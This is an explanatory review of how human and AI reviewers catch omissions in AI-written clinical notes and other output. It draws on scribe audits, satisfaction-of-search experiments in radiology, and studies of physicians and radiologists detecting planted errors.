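# How reviewers can catch what an AI system left out: evidence from radiology, checklist trials and AI judges

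## Omissions in AI work and the terms needed to study them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft clinical notes, summarise records, write software and advise doctors. A person or a second AI system usually reviews the work before anyone relies on it. The reviewer may find a *commission error*, which is a wrong or unsupported statement or action by the AI system. The work may also have an *omission*, which is something that the source or an accepted standard required but the AI system left out. The *source* is the material the reviewer checks the work against, such as a transcript, an image, a set of instructions or a log.

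Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she is allergic to aspirin, and an AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the clinical note, writes a fluent and accurate note that doesn't mention the allergy. The missing allergy is an omission. If the note listed a penicillin allergy instead, it would contain a commission error (penicillin) as well as the omission (aspirin). In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five real scribe products, and two of them left out an aspirin allergy that a pregnant patient had reported. Scribes can also record an allergy without evidence for it. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a census of errors in notes from three commercial scribes, describes a chest-pain consultation in which the patient's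 answer to the allergy question was inaudible. The note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone who urgently needed it.

In the first aspirin case, somebody had said the missing fact, and the scribe only had to copy it from the source. Other omissions concern a finding that nobody has yet put into words. A radiologist, or an AI system that reads scans, may produce a report that doesn't mention a tumour visible on the image, and a reviewer then has only the image to check the report against. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reproduces a classification of 1,269 errors by radiologists, drawn from case conferences at a US Army medical centre. In 42% of them, the radiologist did not report a visible abnormality. A further 22% were classed as satisfaction of search, the greater chance of missing a second abnormality when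 another is present.

An omission can also be an action that never happened. Suppose the clinic instructs an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, to enter every new allergy in the prescribing system. The note may record the aspirin allergy correctly while the agent skips the entry. Rereading the note will not reveal this, so the reviewer needs the instructions and a log of what the agent did.

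### Missing by what standard

Nothing on the page marks an omission. A note that leaves out a patient's aspirin allergy reads just like a note about a patient with no allergies. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical advice from language models, observes that a trusted but incomplete answer "looks identical to one that is comprehensive". To find the gap, a reviewer needs the source, or at least a memory of it. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to spot, because a doctor must recall a missing detail but only has to recognise a wrong one. The study did not test this explanation.

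Even with the source, a reviewer can call an absence an omission only once somebody has decided what the output should contain. A consultation contains small talk, repetition and facts with no bearing on care, and a good note drops most of that. Fox and colleagues acknowledge this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, their companion paper on AI judges (language models prompted to check another system's output). Their test measures whether facts from the transcript appear in the note, which they call a stricter standard than adequate documentation because a concise note can legitimately leave facts out.

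Researchers have made that decision in different ways. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* used the whole transcript as the reference for seven scribes, while acknowledging that transcripts and summaries have different purposes. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, had clinical experts list the key elements of each consultation. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked each physician whether the draft left out anything they would have written. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a program to predict which sentences of a record a clinician would carry over, using summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. All of these methods would presumably catch the aspirin allergy, but they could easily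 disagree about a vitamin supplement or advice to stay off work for a few days.

Definitions of omission also differ on whether a fact must appear in a particular section. For example, an aspirin allergy might appear in the treatment plan but not in the allergy list. Fox and colleagues accepted a mention anywhere in the note for their census. They point out that at least one widely used annotation scheme ties each fact to a required section, so a fact in the wrong section counts as omitted from the right one.

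### Measuring a reviewer

The *detection rate* is the share of flawed items that a reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. Neither means much without the other, since a reviewer who flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Both depend on the *decision threshold*, the amount of evidence the reviewer needs before flagging an item.

Suppose five of ten notes omit an allergy that the patient reported, and a reviewer gives each note a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The flawed notes get 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2, and the sound notes get 8, 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the reviewer flags every note that scores 6 or more, they flag three of the five flawed notes and one of the five sound notes, for a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 4 raises the detection rate to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 40%, but the reviewer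 is no better at telling flawed notes from sound ones.

To measure that ability apart from the threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen flawed item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. The example has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The flawed note with a 9 scores higher than all five sound notes, the 7 and the 6 score higher than four each, the 4 higher than three and the 2 higher than two. That makes 18 of 25 pairs, or an area of 0.72. A reviewer who guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Moving the threshold from 6 to 4 does not change the area.

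The area under the ROC curve does not reflect how common the flaws are, which matters a lot in practice. Suppose 18 notes in 100 contain an omission, and the reviewer catches 60% of the flawed notes but also flags 20% of the sound ones. The reviewer will flag about 11 of the 18 flawed notes and about 16 of the 82 sound ones, so most of the flags will be wrong.

### How often AI output omits things

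Three audits of AI-written clinical notes found that omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. The highest figure comes from Kernberg and colleagues, who had ChatGPT-4, a model long since replaced, write three notes for each of 14 simulated consultations. Anderson and colleagues found 76.3% in tests run between December 2024 and February 2025. Biro and colleagues had medical residents read scripts of real consultations aloud to two commercial AI scribes and then look for errors in the drafts. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

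Kernberg's and Anderson's teams share two researchers, the 14 consultations and the scoring lists, so their agreement is weak evidence of how other clinicians would have scored the notes. Biro's study used the same method for both products, so some of the gap between them probably comes from the scribes themselves.

The 2026 census found a much lower share of omissions, 23.1% of its findings. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three deployed products and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of fault and once for anything else. After a filter for importance, 5,898 suspected errors went to two models from different developers, each instructed to refute the suspicion if it could defend doing so. A third model decided the cases where they disagreed. This left 618 findings. At least one verified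 failure appeared in 31.3% of the notes, and the largest group concerned allergies and medication.

| Audit | Who or what set the standard of completeness | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | Experts' list of key elements | 86.3% of errors |
| Biro and colleagues | Residents who had just read the script aloud | 83% and 54% of errors |
| Anderson and colleagues | Experts' list of key elements | 76.3% of errors |
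| Taylor and colleagues | What each physician would have written | 18% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues | Two AI models with instructions to refute, plus a tiebreak | 23.1% of findings, 15.4% of notes |

The counts differ so much largely because each audit sets its own standard of completeness. In the census, the refuting models upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A suspected fabrication can be checked against the transcript, whereas a suspected omission requires a judgement about what belonged in the note. A model re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions and attributed 42.5% of the rejections to the fact not being material, 22.5% to the fact not being required in that kind of note, and 25% to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. Clinicians may well judge omissions differently. Two of them reviewed 13 rejected findings of various kinds that the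 models had rated important, and judged every one a genuine failure.

Fox and colleagues also measured how much the instruction alone could change the count. They gave one model 1,295 of the suspected errors twice, with the same evidence. The model upheld 9.3% when told to refute where defensible and 79.0% when told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one failure rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. No verdict moved the other way, so this looks like only a shift in the decision threshold. There is no answer key for those suspected errors, so nobody can say which instruction came closer to the truth.

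Strictness cannot fully explain the difference, because the omission share was only 28.2% even under the lenient instruction, well short of 54%. Omissions made up only 31.1% of the suspected errors in that sample, so a reviewer of that pool was unlikely to reach the older audits' figures. The results also depend on what a search looks for. An expert who checks for each item on a list of expected elements will probably find more omissions than a set of searches aimed mostly at other kinds of error. In the one comparison that uses the same unit, the rates are close. Taylor and colleagues' physicians reported omissions in 18% of 356 notes from their own clinics, compared with 15.4% in the census.

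Omissions can also make up a large share of a system's errors without the system being especially prone to them. In *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow instructions, 77.1% of the 8,440 rule violations were failures to do something that a rule required. Most violations were omissions because the test contained 27,306 checks of rules that required something and only 8,443 of rules that forbade an excess. The agents failed the two kinds of check at similar rates, 23.8% and 20.8%. The same caution applies to clinical notes, since a long consultation contains many facts that a note can omit. The share of expected elements left out is a more useful measure here. In Anderson and colleagues' audit, the four commercial scribes left out between 13.3% and 18.7% of the elements on the experts' lists, and the free one left out 34.1%.

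Coding studies also show how much the count of omissions depends on the definition. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counted a missed requirement only where tests of the requested behaviour failed and nothing else broke, and found that one in seven failures fit this description. A skipped formatting rule would count as an omission in *Harness-IF* but could easily go unnoticed in *BOBA*.

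In medical advice, an omission is usually an action that the advice should have included. Wu and colleagues took 100 real questions from doctors to specialists, reworked them to protect patients, and had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions on a scale from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counted as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counted as a harm of commission. In the 2026 version of the study, individual AI systems gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it, so the scoring somewhat favours that result. *IatroBench* (2026), another test of clinical advice, also found higher average scores for omission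 harm than for commission harm in all six models.

The balance between omissions and commission errors can shift as products change. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, which tested only five cases, a newer version of a model cut omissions from 21.6% to 9.3% of the scored items, while commission errors rose from 1.3% to 3.9%. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with a camera made 46 errors, 36 of them commission errors, across 2,160 data points on patients' medicines.

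The most common errors are not always the most dangerous. In Taylor and colleagues' study, physicians saw a risk of serious harm in 7 of the 64 notes with omissions and in 9 of the 41 notes with invented content. But in Anderson and colleagues' audit, 9 of the 13 errors with the potential for severe harm or death involved an omission, including the one about the aspirin allergy.

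## How finding one abnormality makes radiologists miss another

Radiologists noticed in the 1960s that a reader who had found one abnormality on an X-ray often overlooked a second. They guessed that the reader felt satisfied after the first finding and stopped looking, so the error became known as *satisfaction of search*. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), a review of research in radiology and psychology, reports that this guess went untested for about 30 years. Many psychologists now prefer the neutral name *subsequent search misses* because the evidence that people stop early is mixed.

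A doctor who has just corrected a wrong dose in an AI-written note that also leaves out an allergy may be in a similar position to a radiologist who has found one of two abnormalities. Whether correcting the dose makes the doctor more likely to miss the omission depends a good deal on why radiologists miss the second abnormality.

### The standard experiment

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, measured how well readers detected an abnormality with and without a second one added to the image. They took radiographs that showed a real abnormality, the "native lesion", and made a second version of each with a simulated nodule, a small round spot of the kind that can indicate lung cancer. The nodule never overlapped the native lesion, so the lesion was physically identical in both versions. Comparing patients who have two abnormalities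 with patients who have one would show less, because the second abnormality might simply be harder to see. The researchers measured only detection of the native lesion and ignored everything the readers reported about the nodule.

Readers detected the native lesions less accurately when the nodule was present. The area under the ROC curve, averaged over the readers, was significantly smaller (p = 0.025). The evidence was weaker when the researchers pooled all the responses into a single curve and compared the areas (p = 0.080), but the same group found the effect again in later experiments on chest radiographs.

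In this design, a reader might not find the added nodule first, or at all. Adamo and colleagues point out that some of the loss could therefore come from the nodule's presence rather than from finding it. Psychologists later tried to rule this out by counting only the trials in which the searcher found the added target first, but this introduced another bias.

### Four explanations

Suppose a radiologist finds a nodule in the right lung and misses a broken rib on the left. They may have stopped early, satisfied with the nodule. They may have kept looking, but mostly for more nodules because they had just found one. The nodule may have used up attention and working memory (the small store of information a person keeps in mind during a task), so that they looked straight at the fracture without recognising it. Or they may have noticed something odd about the rib but decided not to mention it,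 because finding the nodule had made them require more evidence before reporting another abnormality.

More than one of these explanations could be true, but each should produce different results. If readers stop early, their searches should be shorter. If they search mainly for abnormalities like the first, they should miss the second less often when it resembles the first. If their attention is depleted, they should often look at the abnormalities they miss. If they raise their threshold for reporting an abnormality, they should make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections.

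### Evidence from time and gaze

The first test of early stopping found evidence against it. In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (1991), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues timed ten observers reading chest radiographs. In a typical inspection of 46 seconds, the observers found nodules at 18 seconds and native lesions at 25, and reported false positives at 33. They spent the same total time on images with no lesions, one lesion or two. Interrupting the search to record the detection times also made the observers less accurate.

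Seven years later, the group recorded where 20 radiologists looked on ten radiographs, nine of them with native lesions, again showing each with and without a nodule (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998, *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*). The radiologists looked for 9.4 seconds at native lesions they missed when a nodule was present, compared with 9.5 seconds, before reporting, at native lesions they detected when there was no nodule. They also looked at missed lesions for about as long with a nodule (7.80 seconds) as without one (7.45 seconds).

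Nine abnormal images is a small set, but other work on chest radiographs has found something similar. Adamo and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which readers had looked at about 90% of the second lesions they missed.

The results were different for computed tomography (CT). A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections called slices, so researchers can record how long a reader spends on each part of the body. In *Satisfaction of Search From Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography of the Chest* (2013), Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues had 32 radiology residents and fellows read chest scans with and without added nodules, in two experiments. On average, the readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained the nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest, and their total reading time did not change significantly. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues,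 2026) reports these figures in its account of the study and notes that more experienced radiologists might have behaved differently.

The CT result suggests a flaw in the earlier timing study. Total inspection time includes the time a reader spends examining and reporting the first finding, so it can stay the same even if the reader spends less time searching the rest of the image.

### Faces hidden in forests

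Hollingworth and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of dense forest and jungle, which, like medical images, are cluttered and have no separate objects to check one by one. They used an algorithm to compare each face with the background at every possible position, then put "hard" faces where the background resembled them closely and "easy" faces where it resembled them less.

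As in the radiology experiments, the same scene came in versions with both faces, only the easy face or only the hard face. Each participant saw only one version of a scene. They knew a scene could contain up to two faces. They clicked on each face they found and said whether it looked happy or angry and how sure they were. They ended the search themselves by clicking a red X. The instructions allowed 30 minutes for 60 scenes.

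The researchers recruited 60 lay observers online for the main experiment. For a smaller one, they recruited 18 radiologists at a 2023 congress in Vienna and showed them half as many scenes.

| | 60 lay observers | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy face found when alone | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| Easy face found beside a hard one | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Hard face found when alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Hard face found beside an easy one | 48.1% | 50.0% |
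| Time before giving up, hard face alone and missed | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Time before giving up, easy face found and hard face missed | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

The lay observers found hard faces about ten percentage points less often when an easy face was also present, although the hard faces were identical in both conditions. They also gave up almost four seconds sooner when they had already found an easy face. The time in the table excludes the time they spent reporting faces. With reporting included, the average trial lasted 16.88 seconds when the observer found only the easy face and 16.90 seconds when the observer missed a hard face that was alone. Measuring only total time, as in the 1991 study, would therefore not have revealed that observers stopped early.

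In scenes that contained only an easy face, observers kept searching for another 2.4 to 21.2 seconds after reporting it, depending on the person. Those who searched longer found more of the hard faces in two-face scenes (r = 0.54), and their detection of hard faces fell less when an easy face was also present (r = −0.32). The second correlation concerns satisfaction of search, and it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people. It may understate the link, since each person's loss was calculated from 12 scenes of each kind. It also doesn't prove that longer searching would have prevented the misses, because nobody was made to search longer.

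The mix of scenes gave the lay observers some reason to stop searching once they had found an easy face. An easy face appeared in 36 of the 60 scenes, and only 12 of those 36, or a third, also contained a hard one. Of the 24 scenes without an easy face, half contained a hard one. Hollingworth and colleagues list the small share of two-face scenes, the time limit and the difficulty of the hard faces among the possible reasons why their task produced early stopping when many earlier search tasks had not.

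The radiologists showed the same pattern with a larger loss, but the evidence is much weaker. The researchers calculated that they needed 40 participants but could recruit only 18, each of whom saw six hard faces alone and six beside an easy face. A programming error also lost some of the timings, so the radiologists' 21.2 seconds includes the time they took to report the easy face, and the real gap in search time was probably wider than the table shows. The radiologists were looking for faces in a forest, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would read a chest X-ray.

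### Correcting for selection bias

The 48.1% in the table is calculated from every scene with two faces, including those where the observer found the hard face first. Satisfaction of search is supposed to happen after a first find, so researchers usually also calculate a rate from only the scenes where the observer found the easy target first. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that excluding the other scenes makes the second target look harder to find even when finding the first has no effect on it.

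The restricted rate leaves out hard faces that were found first, even though those are successes. The rate for hard faces shown alone includes all successes, even the quick ones. A fair comparison requires knowing what the restricted rate would be if finding the easy face made no difference.

Call the detection rate for hard faces shown alone P(LS), where LS stands for low salience. Call the share of double detections in which the easy face came first q. Now take only the two-face scenes in which the observer finds the easy face. If that has no effect on the hard face, the observer finds the hard face too in a share P(LS) of these scenes and misses it in a share 1 − P(LS). Restricting the count to scenes where the easy face came first keeps all of the misses but only P(LS) × q of the successes. This gives:

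expected rate = P(LS) × q / (P(LS) × q + 1 − P(LS))

In the lay experiment, observers found both faces in 46.7% of two-face scenes, with the easy face first in 41.1% and the hard face first in 5.6%. The share with the easy face first, q, is therefore 41.1 / 46.7, or 0.88. With P(LS) at 0.583, the remaining successes are 0.583 × 0.88 = 0.513, and the misses are 1 − 0.583 = 0.417. The expected rate is 0.513 / (0.513 + 0.417), or about 55.2%. Hollingworth and colleagues report 55.4%, presumably because they calculated the rate for each participant and then averaged.

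The observed rate was 46.2%, which is 9.2 points below the corrected expectation (p = 0.003). A direct comparison with the 58.3% for hard faces shown alone would have given a loss of 12.1 points, so about a quarter of that apparent loss was due to bias. For the radiologists, the observed rate was 47.4%, compared with a corrected expectation of 66.3%.

Becker and colleagues applied the correction to two of their own experiments, in which students searched for letters, and the effect disappeared in both. In a third data set, from another laboratory, the effect shrank by about half but remained significant. The bias is larger when the order of the finds varies more and when the target is harder to find on its own, so researchers can't subtract a fixed amount from every published effect. Most papers do not report enough data for anyone to apply the correction.

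This bias can affect the radiology experiments only if the researchers discarded cases based on what the reader found. In one influential paper, Berbaum's group kept every case and still found the effect. In another, the effect became significant only when the group limited the analysis to the 85% of cases in which the reader had reported the added abnormality. Becker and colleagues reasonably consider results like that candidates for reanalysis.

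The effect does not always occur either. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* describes two search experiments in which finding one target did not reduce accuracy on the next.

### Tuned searches and depleted attention

The best evidence that finding one target tunes the search toward similar ones comes from simulated baggage screening. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly 100 possible targets, in which searchers missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, for example when both were guns or gun-related items. But searchers still missed some second targets identical to the first, so tuning cannot fully explain the misses.

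Whether the second abnormality resembles the first may matter less for experienced readers. *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023) tested 34 people with experience of breast imaging and 42 students on computer-generated breast images. The images contained up to two lesions, each a mass or a calcification (a small deposit of calcium). The students found 36.7% of second lesions of the same kind as the first but only 18.9% of those of the other kind. The experienced readers found 29.4% and 29.8%, respectively. They still found a second lesion sooner when it matched the first, in 3.9 seconds compared with 5.7 when it didn't, so the first finding may have guided where they looked.

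The participants found 52.2% of lesions shown alone and 29.6% of second lesions, with no significant difference between experienced and inexperienced participants. The true drop is probably smaller than these 22.6 points. The researchers tried to remove the selection bias by comparing each second lesion with the same lesion alone in an otherwise identical image. But Becker and colleagues had found that such matching removed little of the bias in the letter-search data, because the same target in the same layout can be easy on one trial and hard on the next.

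A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the two lesions are equally hard to find, and a reader finds each 52.2% of the time regardless of the other, the reader will find both in 27% of images and exactly one in 50%. The reader therefore finds at least one lesion in 77% of images, and finds the second in about 35% of those. If the matching had removed none of the bias, the real loss would be closer to 6 percentage points than to 23. The true figure is probably in between.

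Most of the support for the depleted-attention explanation comes from laboratory searches for letters. In experiments that Adamo and colleagues review, people missed fewer second targets when the first one vanished after they had found it, which suggests that keeping the first target in mind makes the second harder to find. People were also more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reached it within about 200 to 500 milliseconds of the first. That brief lapse can explain little on a chest X-ray, where readers in the 1991 study found native lesions seven seconds later than nodules on average. Still, radiologists in the 1998 gaze study looked at the missed lesions for several seconds, which fits some failure of recognition better than early stopping.

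Adamo and colleagues propose a theory that combines these ideas. The first target becomes the searcher's *attentional template*, a mental picture of what to look for. The template draws attention towards similar targets and occupies working memory, and both effects fade as the search continues. This would explain why people who search longer miss less. The theory was largely untested when they published it, and the mammogram experiment gives it partial support at best. The experienced readers were faster with similar lesions, as the theory predicts, but no more accurate.

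### Reluctance to report

Recent experiments on chest X-rays suggest that finding one abnormality raises radiologists' threshold for reporting another. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) repeated the standard experiment with digital images instead of film. Twenty radiologists read 64 radiographs twice, once with an added nodule and once without, and half of the images contained other abnormalities. The nodule had no detectable effect on accuracy (P = .93), but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report the other abnormalities (P < .001).

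Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, found the same in 20 radiologists near the end of a working day. When a nodule was present, the rate of correct detections at a mid-range threshold fell from 39% to 33%, and the rate of false positives fell from 10% to 5%. Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 in the earlier example of the ten clinical notes also lowers both rates.

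The readers in the 2013 CT study also missed more abnormalities and raised fewer false alarms, with no change in the area under the curve. When Berbaum and colleagues reanalysed the older film studies in 2015, they found a loss of accuracy as well as a previously unnoticed shift in the threshold. They don't know why the loss of accuracy has since disappeared, but suggest that changes in how radiologists train and work may explain it.

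A radiologist who skips part of an image will report neither the real abnormalities there nor any false ones, so the data will look as if the radiologist had applied a stricter threshold. This may have happened in the CT study, where the stricter threshold came with less time on the slices that contained no abnormality. Berbaum and colleagues argued against this explanation for the 2015 X-rays because the nodule did not change inspection time (P = .58). But the forest experiment showed that total inspection time can hide early stopping, so an incomplete search and a truly stricter threshold remain hard to tell apart on X-rays.

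The experiments don't support a single cause. Early stopping convincingly explains some misses when targets are well camouflaged and time is short, but it cannot explain missed lesions that a radiologist looked at for nine seconds. In the chest X-ray studies of 2015 and 2017, the clearest change was that radiologists reported fewer findings of every kind.

Some obvious remedies have also failed. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) found that computer prompts did not counteract the effect, even though they always marked the nodule correctly. In *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, readers who used a spoken checklist were still reluctant to report further findings.

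### How far the comparison with AI review goes

The comparison is closest when the reviewer only has to decide whether a draft is acceptable. One serious error is enough to send a clinical note back, so a reviewer who stops there has done the job. But if someone then fixes that error and treats the rest of the note as checked, other errors can remain. In the census of scribe notes described earlier, flawed notes had an average of 3.5 verified failures each, so a reviewer who stopped at the first would have missed two or three others on average.

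In the forest experiment, finding one face made it less likely that another remained. Errors in AI drafts may well cluster instead, for instance because a poor recording affects a whole consultation. If so, a reviewer who finds one error has a reason to look harder.

Finding one error may also lead a reviewer to look for more of the same kind. A doctor who notices a wrong dose may go on to check the other doses, which won't reveal that the note leaves out an allergy. The first find could also raise the reviewer's threshold for reporting problems, so that a doubtful omission no longer seems worth mentioning next to an obvious mistake. Both are guesses based on the radiology results.

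A radiologist who keeps looking at an image may find a missed lesion, because it is visible there. Rereading an AI system's draft doesn't help in the same way, because the missing sentence isn't in it, so the reviewer has to search the source.

An omission doesn't look abnormal even in the source transcript, where the patient's mention of her allergy is an ordinary sentence. The reviewer can recognize the error only by remembering or checking that the note has no matching sentence. The radiology experiments did not involve comparing two documents, and the need to do so could cause more missed omissions than any effect of finding a first error.

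An AI-written radiology report is an intermediate case. If the report mentions a nodule but omits a fracture, the reviewer can see the fracture on the image, much as in the standard experiment, but the first finding came from the AI system instead of the reviewer's own search.

These experiments used X-rays, CT scans, simulated mammograms and luggage, letters, and faces in forests. None tested the effect in text review, so we don't know how large it is when people check an AI draft, and it could be zero.

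The 1990 design would suit this question well. Researchers could deliberately leave something out of each note, so that the right answer is known, then make a second version with an obvious wrong dose added and score only whether reviewers report the omission. They would also need notes with nothing left out, with and without the wrong dose, to tell whether the dose error makes reviewers less accurate or just less willing to report omissions. They should also record how long each reviewer spends on the transcript after reporting the dose, since total review time might not show that a reviewer stopped searching early.

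## Whether people find stated errors more easily than missing content

Two studies planted both wrong facts and omissions in medical texts and counted what doctors caught. Neither found a clear difference between the two, although experiments on learning and judgement give good reasons to expect that reviewers would find a missing fact harder to notice than a wrong one, even with no earlier error to distract them.

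### Why missing content should be harder to notice

People and animals learn more easily from the presence of a feature than from its absence, which psychologists call the *feature-positive effect*. Jenkins and Sainsbury demonstrated it in pigeons around 1970. The birds saw two displays that differed only in one small mark, and pecking at one of them produced food. When the marked display produced the food, the birds learned to peck only at that one. When the unmarked display produced the food, most birds kept pecking at both. Newman, Wolff and Hearst found a similar effect in human adults in 1980. Participants tried to work out what made some sets of symbols "good", and they learned the rule much more readily when the good sets contained a particular symbol than when the good sets lacked it.

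These participants had to discover that an absence mattered, whereas a doctor checking a clinical note already knows that allergies belong in it. The effect is therefore more relevant to omissions a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as a passing remark about a relative's illness.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a task closer to reviewing in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start and had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other groups did the same with three branches removed from the tree.

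Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing cases to "all other problems". People who saw the full tree put 7.8 cases there and a total of 39.0 under the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. People who saw the tree without those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 cases under "all other problems", but they put only 14.0 there. Another group saw a tree without the branches for the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. They should have put 61.1 cases under "all other problems", but they put 22.7 there.

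Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure still rose only about half as much as it should have. *Fault Trees* concluded that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". It also found that splitting one branch into two made that kind of fault seem more important, while adding detail to the tree made little difference.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for this insensitivity. People may not think of causes that the tree doesn't show (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a faulty starter motor under the battery because the tree has no better place for it (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility).

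All three could affect someone who reads an AI-written note. A doctor may not think of the missing allergy, may take a vague phrase such as "history reviewed" to cover it, or may assume that the scribe would have recorded it. But people in the fault-tree experiments were estimating frequencies and had not been asked to check whether the tree was complete. A reviewer who is looking for gaps may do better.

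### Physicians checking replies drafted by AI

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the replies contained planted errors, some of which were false statements and others potentially harmful omissions. The physicians could edit each reply before sending it, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors.

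Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed each of the four flawed replies. According to the PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, the average physician missed about two thirds of them, and only one addressed all four.

The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Fox and colleagues take this as a sign that human reviewers miss omissions "but not selectively". By contrast, the AI judges they tested were much worse at detecting missing content than wrong content. The researchers call the comparison only indicative because the two studies used different tasks and texts.

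Four flawed replies are too few to show whether people find stated errors more easily than missing content. If 6 of 20 physicians catch an error, the true detection rate among similar physicians could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. If the researchers had divided the four errors evenly between the two types, each type would have had 40 readings, and they could easily have missed a true gap of as much as 20 percentage points. The choice of errors matters at least as much, because with so few of each type, one very obvious mistake or one very subtle omission could create or hide a difference. The researchers could avoid this problem by using the same fact for both types, for example by deleting an aspirin allergy from some copies of a note and changing it to a penicillin allergy in others.

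The low detection rates also made it hard to see any difference between stated errors and missing content. A physician who barely checks a draft will miss errors of every kind. These physicians seem to have trusted the drafts. In a survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Judging detection by edits also adds some uncertainty. A physician who routinely tells patients to call if they feel worse might fix an omission without noticing it. Another might notice an omission but decide that fixing it isn't worth the effort.

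Expert reviewers also miss most planted errors in work that doesn't involve AI. Schroter and colleagues, in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), sent papers with nine major planted errors each to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine in the first paper, or 29%, and training made only a slight difference. That average doesn't separate missing content from wrong content, but it suggests that the physicians' low scores were not specific to AI drafts.

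### Radiologists checking written reports

Readers catch more errors when finding them is the whole task. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with radiologists on Chinese emergency radiology reports with planted errors. Twelve radiologists each read 100 reports, half of which contained errors. The 64 errors included 12 omissions, 8 insertions of wrong words and 18 confusions of left and right or similar positions. The rest were spelling mistakes and miscellaneous errors such as wrong units.

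| Readers | Omissions found | Insertions found | Position errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 senior radiologists | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| 4 attending radiologists | 67% | 59% | 75% |
| 4 residents | 44% | 41% | 57% |
| All 12 | 62% | 63% | 73% |

The table adds up the results that Shen and colleagues give for each reader. (For one resident, their text gives an omission score of 25%, while their own table gives 42%. Using the lower score would reduce the overall rate only to 60%.) The radiologists found omissions and insertions equally often. They found position errors more often and errors in the miscellaneous group less often, at 55%, so whether stated errors are easier to find than omissions depends on which stated errors one compares.

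The senior radiologists found more of the insertions than of the omissions. That difference is based on only eight insertions and four readers, and the attending radiologists showed the opposite pattern. Overall, readers found omissions and insertions at about the same rate, but the true rates could differ by about 13 points in either direction. The uncertainty is larger still because all 12 readers judged the same 20 errors.

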